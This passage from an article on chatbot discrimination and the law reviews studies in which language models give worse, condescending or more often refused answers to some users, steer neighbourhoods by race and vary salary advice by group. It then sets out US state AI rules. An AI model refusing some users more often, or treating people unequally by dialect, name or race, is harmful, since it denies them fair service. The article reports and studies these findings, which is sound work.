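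Private groups like Open Communities process most housing discrimination complaints, and they are shrinking. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 complaints to private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. HUD refused to share its figures for the first time since the series began in 1996. The alliance attributes the fall to funding cuts that forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. It represents those groups and wants their funding restored, but its explanation is plausible because groups with fewer staff will handle fewer complaints even if landlords discriminate just as much.

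States may make up some of the difference. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (NFHA, 2026).

### Unequal answers that lead to no decision

Cases are harder when a chatbot treats two people differently and nothing further happens. One person gets a lower salary suggestion, a suggestion of a less promising neighbourhood or a more condescending explanation, and never learns what the other was told.

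Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might do, and how a court should treat the writer. The models matched African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial with no evidence except the defendant's words, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English.

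When the researchers mentioned Black people explicitly, the newer models associated them with favourable qualities. Training on human feedback had reduced the prejudice the models showed when race was stated, but not the prejudice triggered by dialect. A company that tests its chatbot only by stating a customer's race could therefore miss the problem.

Nobody lets a chatbot decide a defendant's punishment from a line of text, so those figures show an association rather than an actual practice. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), by Fleisig and colleagues, examines a use closer to customer service. Native speakers rated two models' replies to ten varieties of English. Replies to standard American and British English were rated better than replies to the other eight, which included Nigerian, Indian and African American English. The replies to those eight were 19% worse for stereotyping, 25%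 worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for lack of comprehension.

A chatbot may refuse to answer some users more often than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user whose first language was not English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

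Advice about money and housing can also vary by race. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 questions such as how much to offer for a car, changing only the other person's name. Names common among Black women led to the worst outcomes overall. The gaps largely disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as a published price for the car. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to recommend neighbourhoods in large American cities and found that its recommendations changed with the race of the person looking.

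As with résumés, the direction of the bias varies. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that open models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, but higher salaries to women than to men. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied ChatGPT's responses to users whose names it had access to. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

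OpenAI had an interest in that result, but its researchers had access to the kinds of questions people really ask, while the other experiments used questions chosen to expose bias. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may treat people almost equally across millions of requests for recipes and still give unequal advice on pay. None of these experiments covers a model released in 2026, so they are better evidence of what a landlord or bank should test than of how its current chatbot behaves.

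Whether an unequal answer is illegal depends mainly on who supplies the chatbot.

| Unequal answer | Supplier of the chatbot | Law most likely to apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different neighbourhoods by race | Letting agent | Fair Housing Act | HUD requires intent for steering |
| Lower pay offer to a woman | Employer | Title VII or the Equal Pay Act | Finding out what men were offered |
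| Discouraging loan advice by race | Lender | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The rule on discouragement now covers only certain statements |
| Lower salary suggestion to a woman | Developer of a general chat model | California's Unruh Civil Rights Act | Proving intentional discrimination |
| Worse service to a dialect speaker | Any business | State civil rights law, or EU law on equal treatment | Linking dialect to race or ethnic origin |

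The employment and credit statutes regulate employers and lenders, so they don't cover a developer whose model gives a member of the public bad advice about a salary or a loan. The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory statements is broader, because it applies to anyone who makes such a statement about the sale or rental of a home. But general advice that a user would "feel at home" in a district may not be about the sale or rental of any particular home.

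California's Unruh Act guarantees full and equal services in all business establishments, which could include a chat service. But except in disability cases, a plaintiff generally has to prove intentional discrimination, and the developer will say that it intended to treat everyone alike. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 is more promising for the user because it prohibits indirect discrimination without requiring intent. It covers services available to the public, including housing. A customer would still need evidence of unequal treatment, which is difficult to get for someone who has seen only their own conversation.

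### Where legislators drew the line

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a general law on the use of AI in important decisions. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care against discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the systems' effects, notify people and offer an appeal. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about things like a job, a loan or a home.

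The act then listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters. The last item was technology that "communicates with consumers in natural language" to give information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions. To qualify, it had to be subject to "an accepted use policy that prohibits generating content that is discriminatory or harmful". Any technology on the list lost its exemption if it made a covered decision or was a substantial factor in one.

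A chatbot that screened renters and rejected those with vouchers would therefore have been high-risk, but one that told a renter that "most people with vouchers look elsewhere" probably would not have been, since the renter would have left before there was a decision. The accepted use policy requirement added little protection, because a policy only had to exist, whether or not the chatbot complied with it, and most developers of general chat models already had one. Businesses also had to tell consumers that they were talking to an AI system unless this was obvious.

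Colorado never applied these duties, because legislators postponed them from February to June 2026 and then replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology, which applies from January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences an important decision, so it still does not clearly cover a chatbot conversation that ends without one.

California has no equivalent exemption for conversational tools. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They exclude a list of tools, such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers, provided the tools don't replace human judgment, but chatbots are not on the list. The rules apply only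 to decisions that provide or deny things like housing, credit, work or health care, and only to businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy act.

If Richardson had used the same chatbot in Los Angeles in 2027, she could have argued that its flat refusal denied her housing without human review. If she were right, the landlord would have owed her advance notice and usually a way to opt out or appeal. The landlord would reply that the chatbot had only described a policy that people had chosen. A renter whom a chatbot discouraged but did not refuse would have a much weaker argument.

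The automated-decision rules in Connecticut's 2026 act, SB 5, cover employment and do not protect tenants. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can trigger the employer's duty to notify them, but one that discourages an applicant with an answer about parental leave does not, because its output plays no part in a decision. The act's safety rules for companion chatbots address risks such as self-harm, not unequal advice.

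### The case for exempting conversation

Supporters of these exemptions argue that small landlords would switch off their chatbots if every such tool needed an annual impact assessment and an appeals process. Renters would then lose a tool that can tell them at midnight whether a building has a lift, and that may be easier to use than an office for those who dislike phone calls or speak little English. Supporters also question what a renter would appeal when nobody has made a decision.

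Laws that require companies to assess how information and recommendations affect different groups can also be challenged on free speech grounds, because they regulate what people may read, and American courts are suspicious of that. A law that bans landlords from stating an illegal preference is easier to defend, because the statement is part of an illegal transaction.

A landlord whose chatbot was exempt from Colorado's AI act still had to comply with the Fair Housing Act. If the chatbot said "no children," the landlord would have been liable whether or not the system was high-risk under the Colorado act. Open Communities brought its case without relying on an AI law.

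That is a good reason not to force chatbots into rules designed for scores, but it holds only if someone notices the illegal answer. The renter usually sees one conversation, the landlord may never read it, and the groups that test for discrimination have less money than they did. A narrower duty would meet most of the objections. Landlords, lenders and employers could ask their chatbots a fixed set of questions under different names and in different dialects, repeat them after each update, and keep the transcripts. The questions for a leasing chatbot could start with the one Richardson asked.
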